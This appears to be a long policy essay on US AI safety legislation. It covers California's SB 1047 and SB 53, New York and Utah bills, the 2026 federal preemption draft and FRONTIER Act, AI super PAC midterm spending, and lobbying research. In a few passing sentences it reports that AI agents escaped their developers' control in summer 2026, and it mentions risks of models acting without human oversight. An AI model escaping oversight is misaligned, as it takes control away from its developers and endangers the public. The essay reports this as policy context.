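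Wiener said in Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) that he had addressed the industry's "core concerns". But in a coalition letter of 23 August, published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), trade groups still opposed the bill for "regulating the technology itself". They also quoted Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, who called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

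The state Senate gave the bill final approval, 30 to 9, on 29 August, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his veto message, quoted by The Hill, he objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. None of the August concessions dealt with this objection, and exempting people who adapted models cheaply had narrowed the bill further.

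### The governor's experts and a second bill

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to recommend an approach. In its final report, published in June 2025, the group called for companies to be more open about their safety practices and to report serious incidents, and for stronger whistleblower protections. It did not endorse a particular bill.

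Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January. Encode and Economic Security California Action were again sponsors, this time with the Secure AI Project. In their letter of support, they matched each main recommendation in the experts' report to a part of the bill. This gave Newsom political cover, since he would be signing what his own experts had recommended. It also made it harder to ask for anything the report had left out.

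The bill's supporters included trade unions, the California Democratic Party, the University of California and Anthropic. An Assembly committee approved an early version by 10 votes to none. Wiener then narrowed it "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). He removed a requirement that companies undergo independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped protection for whistleblowers who worked for contractors. He also raised the annual revenue above which the strictest duties applied from $100 million to $500 million.

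The committee had passed the stronger version unanimously, so legislators don't seem to have been the main obstacle. The cuts were more likely meant to reduce the companies' opposition and the risk of another veto. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records that the Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto.

### What the sponsors gave up and gained

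| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Write a safety plan and follow it |
| Liability | Civil penalties if a violation causes harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, even if nobody is harmed |
| Audits | Independent audits under binding state rules | None required; companies describe how they use outside assessors |
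| Transparency | Publish safety protocol and audit reports | Publish safety plan and a report on each new model |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, with some provision for contractors | Employees whose job involves the most serious risks |

The sponsors' biggest loss was the state's power to judge whether a company's precautions are good enough. A company could comply with SB 53 by publishing a weak plan and following it. Without audits, the public also has to rely largely on the company's own account of whether it followed the plan. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the companies with the strictest duties.

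SB 53 also covers fewer incidents. The theft of a model, for example, counts only if it leads to death or injury. But the state can penalise a company for breaking its own safety plan before anything goes wrong, whereas SB 1047, after its August 2024 amendments, would have penalised a company only if its violation caused harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which the public might never hear about.

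Much of SB 53 matches what Anthropic asked for in July 2024, including the 15-day deadline and letting companies write their own plans. The governor's experts also favoured transparency, so the match doesn't prove that Anthropic got its way. The sponsors eventually got less than Anthropic had offered in one respect, since SB 53 has no rule letting courts count a poor safety plan against a company after a catastrophe.

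Newsom objected that SB 1047 left out smaller models, but SB 53, which he signed, does too. It uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and puts its main duties on an even smaller group of companies. He may have cared less about covering small models once the duties on large ones were lighter. Whatever his reason, the sponsors could not have learned from his veto message alone what he would sign.

### The subpoenas

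In August 2025, while the sponsors were still negotiating over SB 53, a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home at dinnertime with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin had become Encode's general counsel, and the subpoena asked for all his private communications about SB 53, according to Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode itself, along with Tyler Johnston and the watchdog group he founded, the Midas Project, which supported the bill.

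OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its legal fight with Elon Musk over the company's restructuring. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the brief and Encode's incomplete disclosure of its funding raised legitimate questions about whether Encode was working with a competitor. He called subpoenas a normal way to gather information in a lawsuit. He also told critics that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only suggested ways to harmonise it with other standards, as The Decoder reported.

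Encode replied that Musk did not fund it and refused to hand over documents. Johnston said he would happily have answered a question about Musk's money, but that OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

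Encode's court brief gave OpenAI a separate reason to ask about Musk, so Encode's work on SB 53 can't fully explain the subpoenas. But the brief doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state bill. Whatever OpenAI intended, Encode had only three full-time employees and had to spend time dealing with lawyers during the last weeks of negotiations. Legislative staff may also write less frankly to a sponsor if a company might obtain their messages.

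Calvin waited until Newsom had signed the bill before giving his full account because he didn't want news coverage to become about Encode fighting OpenAI. During the negotiations, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. Calvin thought this could have exempted the largest developers from the bill's main duties. The final law has a much narrower provision that lets the state accept federal rules on incident reporting in place of its own.

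### New York follows California

In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, which initially put stricter requirements on developers than California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated with the bill's authors to bring it closer to California's law, according to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*. She signed the bill in December 2025. According to PYMNTS, it requires developers to disclose their risk assessments and how they plan to reduce the risks. Its rules on safety plans and incident reports closely follow SB 53.

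Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states when he signed it. This helped New York's advocates, because Hochul could point to an existing law that companies had already accepted, which made it easier for her to sign something. But it also gave her a reason to refuse anything stronger. She could now use a concession that California's sponsors had made to win over Newsom. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, praised her for moving the bill towards California's.

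### Utah's "unfixable" bill

Utah should have been a good place to pass a state AI law if such laws had failed only because Republicans saw them as a Democratic cause. Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google sales manager, introduced HB 286 in January 2026, and Encode and the Secure AI Project publicly supported it. Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* reported a survey, released with the bill, in which 90 per cent of Utah voters favoured requiring safety protocols. The survey question mentioned protecting children but not any possible drawbacks.

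The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) copies much of California's SB 53, including its revenue threshold and reporting deadlines. It adds a plan to protect children from chatbots and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. On 27 January, a House committee approved the bill 8–0, with two members absent.

White House officials had several conversations with Fiefia and urged him to drop the bill, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They suggested no changes that would make it acceptable, and one reportedly said nothing Fiefia could do would make him happy. On 12 February, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent the Utah Senate's majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, without saying why.

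The bill never got a vote in the full House. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) says the House majority leader moved to "circle" the bill, or put it on hold, days after the memo, but the legislative record in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* dates this to 5 February, a week before the memo. If the record is right, the memo can't have caused the initial delay. Private pressure might have, since Axios reported on 15 February that the conversations had taken place over the previous two weeks.

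House Speaker Mike Schultz later gave his own reason, telling reporters that he understood the administration's concerns about states "telling the federal government around what to do on national security" (Cabrera 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*). This is a poor description of HB 286, which regulated companies, excluded risks arising from the federal government's lawful activities, and let Utah accept equivalent federal reporting rules. The House had meanwhile passed Fiefia's separate bill on companion chatbots, so his colleagues had not stopped working with him.

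In California, companies and the governor had objections that Wiener could try to meet. In Utah, Fiefia had nobody to bargain with, because the White House wanted no bill at all. Republican legislators from other states protested in a joint letter (Mintz, 2026), and a group of bereaved parents asked Utah's leaders to revive the bill, but the state House let it die in March.

In June, after defying the White House, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The result may reassure other Republicans who are thinking of writing an AI bill, though it doesn't show that voters chose him because of his.

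### Depending on one legislator

Wiener mainly gave the California groups a second attempt. He introduced SB 53 a little over three months after a governor of his own party vetoed the earlier bill, when many legislators would have dropped the issue. Two of the three original sponsors stayed with him, so the coalition did not have to start again. He could also use relationships in the legislature that the groups did not have.

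The sponsors had to accept his judgement in return. An author decides which amendments to take, and a sponsor that dislikes them can object or withdraw its name but can't take back the bill. When Wiener removed the audits, the sponsors could either support what was left or oppose the only AI safety bill likely to pass that year, and they chose to support it. Bores has since lost his race for Congress, but Wiener won his, so anyone who wants to restore the audits in California will need a new author.

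A champion also has limited power over the people who make the final decision. Wiener won large majorities for SB 1047 but could not get it signed. Bores had to accept Hochul's changes, and Fiefia could not get a floor vote. SB 1047's sponsors might have done better to find out what Newsom would sign before offering concessions to companies, though a governor has little reason to commit early.

### Capture, compromise or first step?

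SB 53 is easier to test for capture than most AI policies because a legislative committee recorded what was cut and said that the cuts addressed the opposition's concerns. That is good evidence of industry influence, but Carpenter and Moss's test also requires that policy be repeatedly directed away from the public interest. Large developers had previously followed safety plans only voluntarily, and SB 53 made these plans enforceable while giving smaller companies lighter duties or none. The law is better described as a compromise than as capture, although the companies got much of what they wanted.

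Supporters have called SB 53 a first step, but it will be one only if later laws go further. So far, New York has lowered its standard towards California's, and Utah's attempt to go somewhat further has failed. Illinois SB 315, from 2026, is a step forward if it restores something that California gave up, such as independent audits, but not if it only repeats the duty to publish a plan. Congress could also override all these laws.

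SB 53 has at least given advocates something to enforce. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without following its own safety plan. OpenAI denied this. Fortune (2026) reported that the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure how well a model can work on its own for long periods, and said it relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgement. Calvin replied that the plan did not look ambiguous to him. An independent auditor would have examined this kind of question under SB 1047, whereas SB 53 lets a watchdog group publish an accusation but the attorney general decides whether to sue.

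## The federal AI bill and the midterm elections of 2026

Congress could override the AI laws of California, New York and every other state with a single law. Lawyers call this preemption. Technology companies have complained about a "patchwork" of state rules since Californians adopted a privacy law by ballot in 2020, as Butler recounts in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025). AI safety groups helped defeat one preemption plan in 2025. A year later, a Democrat who shared many of their concerns proposed another, this one with federal safety rules, and a leading safety group bought advertisements against her.

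### The moratorium vote

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz led an effort to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The House passed the ban as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to remove it.

The groups that fought the moratorium had little else in common. *The Flood*, a July 2026 essay by Leicht, counts child-safety groups, trade unions and populists among them, and places members of the alliance everywhere from the Democratic convention to the right-wing site Breitbart. They could work together because they only had to agree that states should be free to pass AI laws, and could still disagree about what those laws should contain.

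The Trump administration gave them reasons to stay together. It tried to put the ban into a defence bill, and when that failed, Trump signed an executive order in December. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress for a single national standard. According to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026), Blackburn was by then promoting preemption herself, in a bill that combined it with protections for children, artists and conservative speech. At least one of the 99 senators had therefore objected only to preemption that offered nothing in return.

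### What the June draft offered

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte, a California Republican, chairs his party's policy committee in the House. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had earlier written bills to make social media companies more transparent. Two more members from each party joined them.

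The draft's main safety rules covered companies that had trained a frontier model (one of the largest and most capable) and took in more than $500 million a year. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that each company would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. These included the risk that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people by helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction or by acting without meaningful human oversight. Licensed outside auditors with full access to the company's records, staff and systems would check every six months that it was following its plan. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models by voluntary agreement, a basis in law and $300 million over three years.

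In exchange, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office named two California laws that would be wholly or partly overridden, one on disclosing training data and one on watermarking. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", in her office's word, and state attorneys general would enforce the federal standards instead. States would keep their laws on how people use AI and their general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

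For a group worried about catastrophes, the audits were the best reason to accept the draft. California's sponsors had given up audits to get SB 53 signed. Trahan says Illinois now has the country's first law requiring independent safety audits of frontier developers, but that law requires one audit a year, and the draft required two. Like the other side of the exchange, the audit and transparency duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

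### The advertisements and the letters

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a safety group in Washington, began running ads in Massachusetts a few days before the draft came out. The ads urged Trahan "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation"; she was already known to be considering such a ban. ARI's president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor for state laws into a federal ceiling.

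The advertisements connected preemption with civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and one closed with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht complains that they omitted the draft's safety rules.

Under the draft's wording, states would have kept most of the laws that protect people from such harms, because they could still regulate how companies deploy AI and how people use it. The critics' better argument was that courts might not separate development from deployment and use. If a state forbids chatbots to encourage suicide, a company may have to train its model differently to comply, and could argue that the state is therefore regulating development. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast. They included Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican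 whose AI bill the White House had opposed.

Two days later more than 130 organisations asked the leaders of both parties to reject the draft. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) names the service workers' union SEIU, Common Cause and Public Citizen among the signatories. The groups wrote that only the states were enforcing protections for the public against AI, and that the few existing state laws did not conflict with one another. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Two technology trade associations supported it.

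Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft for being bipartisan and for taking loss of control seriously, but said its protections did not justify overriding state laws.

Trahan defended herself in an interview in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), calling the draft "an opening bid, not a final answer". She said she would accept preemption only in exchange for the strongest possible federal standard, and that preemption without one was just a moratorium. She argued that a single standard made sense for building models, while states would keep control where AI affects people directly, in housing, hiring, health care and credit. She also defended the expiry date, which would be December 2029 if the bill passed in 2026. She said Congress had never seriously re-examined Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability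 for what their users post, and she wanted the expiry date to force it to revisit AI.

If the draft was a starting point for negotiation, its opponents had good reason to attack the clause they most disliked while it could still change. But they could have done so without suggesting that Trahan didn't care about murdered children.

### Was it wise to attack a willing sponsor?

Leicht liked the draft but thinks it would probably have failed anyway. He is more worried about what other politicians learned from the episode. He imagines a member of Congress who cares about AI safety but disagrees with the safety groups about copyright, privacy or economic regulation. This member might have proposed a new kind of compromise, but after seeing what happened to Trahan, expects to be scolded and targeted by an advertisement, and so avoids the subject.

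His second criticism is that the 2025 alliance is good at blocking bills but can't easily accept one. Under any deal that traded preemption for narrow rules on catastrophic risk, its unions and child-safety groups would lose state laws they care about and get little for themselves. The environmental groups in USCAP had been tied to companies and kept conceding, whereas the safety groups had tied themselves to allies who would not concede on preemption.

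As Leicht reconstructs it, the coalition had concluded that Congress would have to offer more each year, because states were passing more laws and voters were becoming more worried about AI, so it made sense to defeat an early deal and wait for a better one. He calls this reasonable but says it has drawbacks. The main risk is that the better deal never comes, or that a disaster happens while the largest developers are still free of federal audits. But if the June draft had no real chance of passing, as Leicht believes, the coalition lost very little by opposing it, and the case against the advertisements depends on how they affected other politicians.

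There is little sign so far that they frightened many people away. Trahan kept writing AI bills, including a draft that would make developers liable for some harms without overriding state law. In November, members of both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, which more than two dozen have joined, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But this evidence is limited, because a politician who decides to avoid AI leaves no record of it, and by November an election had made the subject much more attractive to politicians.

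### From a ban to a floor

As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it up. In July, the House Science Committee approved eleven bills containing most of the package. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July.

Under the new bill, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The bill expressly protected state laws for minors and rules on what states buy. This looks narrower than a ban on every state law about developing models, but it still covered most of what SB 53 does.

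On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders, asking Congress to set binding standards, compulsory audits and "a strong floor" that states could go beyond. The letter described a bill the signatories could accept, whereas in June the opponents had asked Congress to reject one. However, the letter went to the Senate, and Trahan sits in the House.

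The day after the letter, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. On 3 November, Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws and leave stronger ones standing. If the federal law required an audit every six months, a state could require one every three months but could not reduce the requirement to one a year. The comparison would be harder if a state required faster incident reports than Congress but weaker audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether such a law was "more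 protective".

| | Draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's revision, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Those "specifically regulating the development" of models | New duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Only those weaker than the federal law |
| Main safety rules | Published plans, audits every six months | Published plans, incident reports, outside verification | Adds evaluators inside the largest companies, reports of near misses, and government power to order fixes or pause a model |
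| Obernolte's position | Co-author | Co-author | Has not signed on |

The revision isn't yet a bill. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Trahan had not released the revision's full text. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. At a Washington panel on 1 December, Fiefia still argued against the version with a time limit, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

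### Why did Trahan change the clause?

The opponents' pressure best explains which part of the bill Trahan changed. Unions, state legislators and the leaders of her own party's AI commission had all attacked the same provision in June, and the September letter asked for almost exactly what she proposed in November. She gives them some credit in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), where she says she is revising the bill "to reflect months of feedback from a broad coalition of stakeholders". The July bill was also narrower than the June draft, and it appeared more than three months before the election.

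None of this shows that ARI's advertisements were effective. Trahan had promised to revise the draft before she heard most of the criticism, and legislators routinely thank the public for its feedback. Opposition from the Democrats' AI commission may well have worried her more than a campaign in her home state, because she would need their votes. Without the advertisements, she would still have faced the state lawmakers' letter, the unions and her own colleagues.

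The timing suggests that the election prompted the change. The FRONTIER Act kept its preemption clause through more than three months of criticism, and Trahan replaced it 16 days after Democrats won the House. Until then, a bill needed the support of Republican leaders to reach the floor, and most of them wanted preemption. Trahan writes that the safety rules in the July bill "once felt like the best we could hope for in a Republican-controlled Congress". Other Democrats were moving the same way, and National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* finds that their proposals generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed. Obernolte's hesitation also fits this explanation if his support depended on preemption, though the revision also contains new safety duties that he may dislike.

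The summer's accidents, in which AI agents escaped their developers' control, better explain those new duties. Near-miss reports, evaluators inside the companies and the power to pause a model are natural responses to such accidents. Trahan's other stated reason for revising the bill is fast-changing risks, especially AI systems that help to build their successors. But the accidents are not an obvious reason to prefer state laws to a strong federal one. They could have affected the preemption clause indirectly, by helping Democrats to win. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters thought AI would harm society more than help it, and more than half said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Many were probably thinking of electricity bills and jobs as well as runaway agents.

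The combined opposition made the clause embarrassing for a Democrat to keep, and the election result allowed Trahan to drop it. If Republicans had held the House, she would probably have had to choose between something like the July clause and no bill.

By waiting, the coalition has therefore gotten a better-worded bill, but the bill has not yet become law. Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to reach 60 votes, and Trump can veto whatever passes. A bill sponsored by Obernolte would have had a better chance of winning those four votes. If the revised bill fails for lack of Republican support, Leicht will be able to argue that the coalition gave up real audits for better wording that never became law.

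### The election groups

The coalition was also spending money on elections. Its main opponent is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that began in August 2025 and wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. The network's largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It copied the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake, which had spent heavily in 2024 against candidates who wanted stricter rules for crypto. Leading the Future's advertisements often don't mention AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that the network planned to talk about issues such as jobs and immigration instead.

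Carson co-founded a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who favour stricter rules. The network has a nonprofit, Public First Action, and an election arm for each party. In July the nonprofit announced a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

Guardrails Alliance, a much smaller super PAC, started in June with about $5 million from technology workers, unions and parents (Constantin, *Guardrails Alliance*, 2026). In October it spent $1.2 million against two Republicans and a Democrat whom Leading the Future supported (Curi, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, 2026). That week a group called Guardrails Action warned politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety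 rules (Gold, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, 2026).

### The Bores primary

The two large networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. According to Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’*, Leading the Future attacked him for his earlier job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, rather than for his AI law. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

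Published totals for the race differ:

- On 10 June, about two weeks before the vote, Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s* put Leading the Future's attacks on Bores at $5.7 million.
- After the general election, Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gave more than $8.1 million for Leading the Future and about $15 million for Public First, or some $23 million together.
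- Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $21.3 million from both networks in federal election filings.
- Leicht's essay has $19 million.

The June figure is low because it does not include the last two weeks of advertising. The small remaining gap may come from costs that a network counts as part of a campaign but does not report as spending for or against a candidate.

Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted, but its money probably did not decide the race. Leicht says that Lasher was the presumptive nominee from the start. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry kept one advocate of regulation out of Congress but got another. The race also hurt the group's fundraising. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

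The result was no better for Public First, which spent almost twice as much as its opponent and lost. Leicht concludes from this that when two networks each need to prove they can win, they spend heavily in the same district and cancel each other out, while other candidates decide it is safer to say nothing about AI.

### What 10 of 17 and 41 of 48 can tell us

Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates it supported won (59 per cent). Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won (85 per cent), with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published the figures.

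These totals are not strictly comparable with other counts. Stan cites a tracker's count of $79 million spent by all AI super PACs on House and Senate races, well below the two networks' combined $117 million. Some of the difference is money for state races, such as the $2 million or more that Leading the Future spent on Florida's next governor. Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028*, citing federal filings, says that Leading the Future's central committee transferred $47 million to other committees by mid-October. Adding that sum to what those committees then spent on advertising counts the same dollars twice.

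The win rates are even less informative, because a network with a much lower win rate can have much more influence on the results. Suppose one network supported 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 95 per cent chance of winning, and eight in toss-up races. It could expect 42 winners out of 48 even if its money changed nothing. If another network supported 20 underdogs and raised each one's chance from 40 to 50 per cent, it could expect ten winners, two more than without its help.

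Leading the Future looks much like the first network. It spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest contested race was for a Senate seat in South Carolina, where the Republican it supported lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Public First took more risks, but its record also depends on the national result. Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, probably more because their party had a bad year than because of AI.

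Public First's money also did not give Democrats the majority that changed Trahan's position. Democrats won at least 41 more House seats than the 218 they needed, and Public First backed ten winners, at least one of them a Republican.

A better measure would be what the winners do in office. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. Both would favour regulation without further persuasion. It also helped Valerie Foushee of North Carolina survive a close primary. Foushee co-chairs the Democratic commission whose leaders rejected the June draft, so this spending may have kept an ally in a position to press Trahan, although other leaders of the commission took the same view. Leading the Future has had less success with some of its winners. Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI regulation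 after accepting its help.

Leading the Future may still benefit from its spending. Access to friendly members can be enough to delay or weaken a bill, and blocking a law takes far fewer votes than passing one. The group's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". But Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser quoted in the syndicated story that NDTV Profit carried, predicted that members would fear voters much more than the industry's spending. Voters had just approved limits on data centres in almost every place that voted on them.

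### Public First and Anthropic

ARI could attack Trahan because it did not depend on her goodwill. Public First does not depend on officials' goodwill either, but it does depend on funding from a company that Congress is trying to regulate. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has personally given the network $1 million. Because the nonprofit can keep its donors' names secret, outsiders cannot work out how much of its income comes from people with a stake in AI.

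Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats the midterm spending as one industry's attempt to buy influence. It counts Anthropic, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz among a small set of donors who together gave more than $180 million to groups involved in the midterms. The total doesn't show that the two sides spent millions fighting each other over Bores, but both use fortunes made in technology to help choose the people who will write AI law.

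Anthropic answered that "vast resources" had gone to groups that oppose AI safeguards and that few organised efforts existed on the other side (Pigman, 2026, *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*). Anthropic also stipulates that its money must not pay for election campaigns. Public First says it wants tighter rules than its rival does. It also says the public agrees with it, and polls support this.

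Anthropic's condition offers less protection than it seems to. If the company pays for a nonprofit's research, staff and issue advertising, the nonprofit can spend other donors' money on elections. The condition also covers only how Public First spends the money, not the more important risk that the network will avoid positions its largest known donor would dislike.

There is no sign of this on preemption. Carson fought a single weak national rule, even though it would have spared Anthropic from state laws too. Unions and Public Citizen also fought it, and Public Citizen openly criticises the AI companies' election spending, so it is hard to see Anthropic's money as the reason for Carson's position. ARI signed the September letter complaining that AI companies had not been fully open about accidents involving their unreleased models, and the letter made no exception for Anthropic. *Anthropic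 готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026) reports that Public First's internal plan for 2027 still calls for federal laws that leave states free to pass their own.

But Anthropic had supported SB 53, so defending state laws of that kind strained the relationship little. The new Congress may provide harder tests. Trahan wants the government to be able to pause a company's models, and her other draft would let people sue developers for harm their systems cause. House Democrats have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. If Public First campaigns for such measures even when they would cost Anthropic money or embarrass it, that will be better evidence of independence than any condition on a grant. If it stays silent only on those measures while unions and consumer groups keep pressing for them, people will have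 good reason to suspect that the funding is why.

Guardrails Alliance avoids relying on one company, but its starting budget was about a twelfth of what Public First spent. Leicht expects much more money soon, because many employees of AI companies will become rich when their firms go public. In keeping with his earlier plan to split up the field, he wants the money to reach many separate groups with different politics, which would make them less dependent on Anthropic's management. Many of the new donors would still owe their wealth to shares in the companies that Congress wants to regulate.

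## What studies of lobbying have measured

Nobody can be sure how the advertisements against Lori Trahan in the summer of 2026 affected her bill, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. The same is true of Ralph Nader's attacks, ACT UP's protests and ControlAI's briefings. Political scientists and economists have tried to address this problem by comparing thousands of lobbyists, or by running experiments that randomly select which legislators a group approaches. They have learned a fair amount about who gets meetings and what clients pay for, but less about what changes policy.

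### Why famous cases mislead

People remember campaigns that won dramatically or failed at great expense. Suppose 100 campaigns attack the officials they lobby, another 100 work quietly with them, and ten of each succeed. If historians write about eight of the successes that came from attacking officials and two of those that came from working with them, readers will think attacking works four times as well. Quiet successes are easy to miss because ministers usually prefer to take the credit themselves. Historians also rarely write about groups that fail early, such as one that offends its only friendly legislator and closes within a year.

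Groups choose whom to approach, which makes the effect of lobbying hard to measure. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, explain how this affects research on donations. If donors give to legislators who agree with them, and legislators like meeting people who agree with them, donors will get more meetings even if the money has no influence. If donors instead give to legislators who doubt them, the money may win meetings and still appear to have no effect, because those legislators were less friendly to begin with.

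Comparing officials whom advocates criticised with officials they left alone can mislead, because advocates mostly criticise officials who are already moving away from them. Criticism would seem to drive officials away even if it had no effect. An experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random which offices get a letter. The two groups of offices should otherwise be alike, so any large difference afterwards is probably due to the letter.

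### Do donors get better meetings?

In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, wanted members of Congress to cosponsor a bill to ban a chemical. It approached 191 House members from one party who had not yet cosponsored it. In each district, the group found about a dozen of its own members who had given money to political campaigns and would attend a meeting. It then emailed the representative's office to request the meeting. The email described the visitors as "local campaign donors" to 64 randomly chosen offices and as "local constituents" to the other 127.

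The percentages that Kalla and Broockman published correspond to these numbers of offices:

| Most senior person who met the group | Told "constituents" | Told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 3 | 5 |
| Chief of staff | 0 | 3 |
| Legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 4 | 4 |
| Less senior staff | 48 | 19 |
| Nobody | 72 | 33 |
| **All offices** | **127** | **64** |

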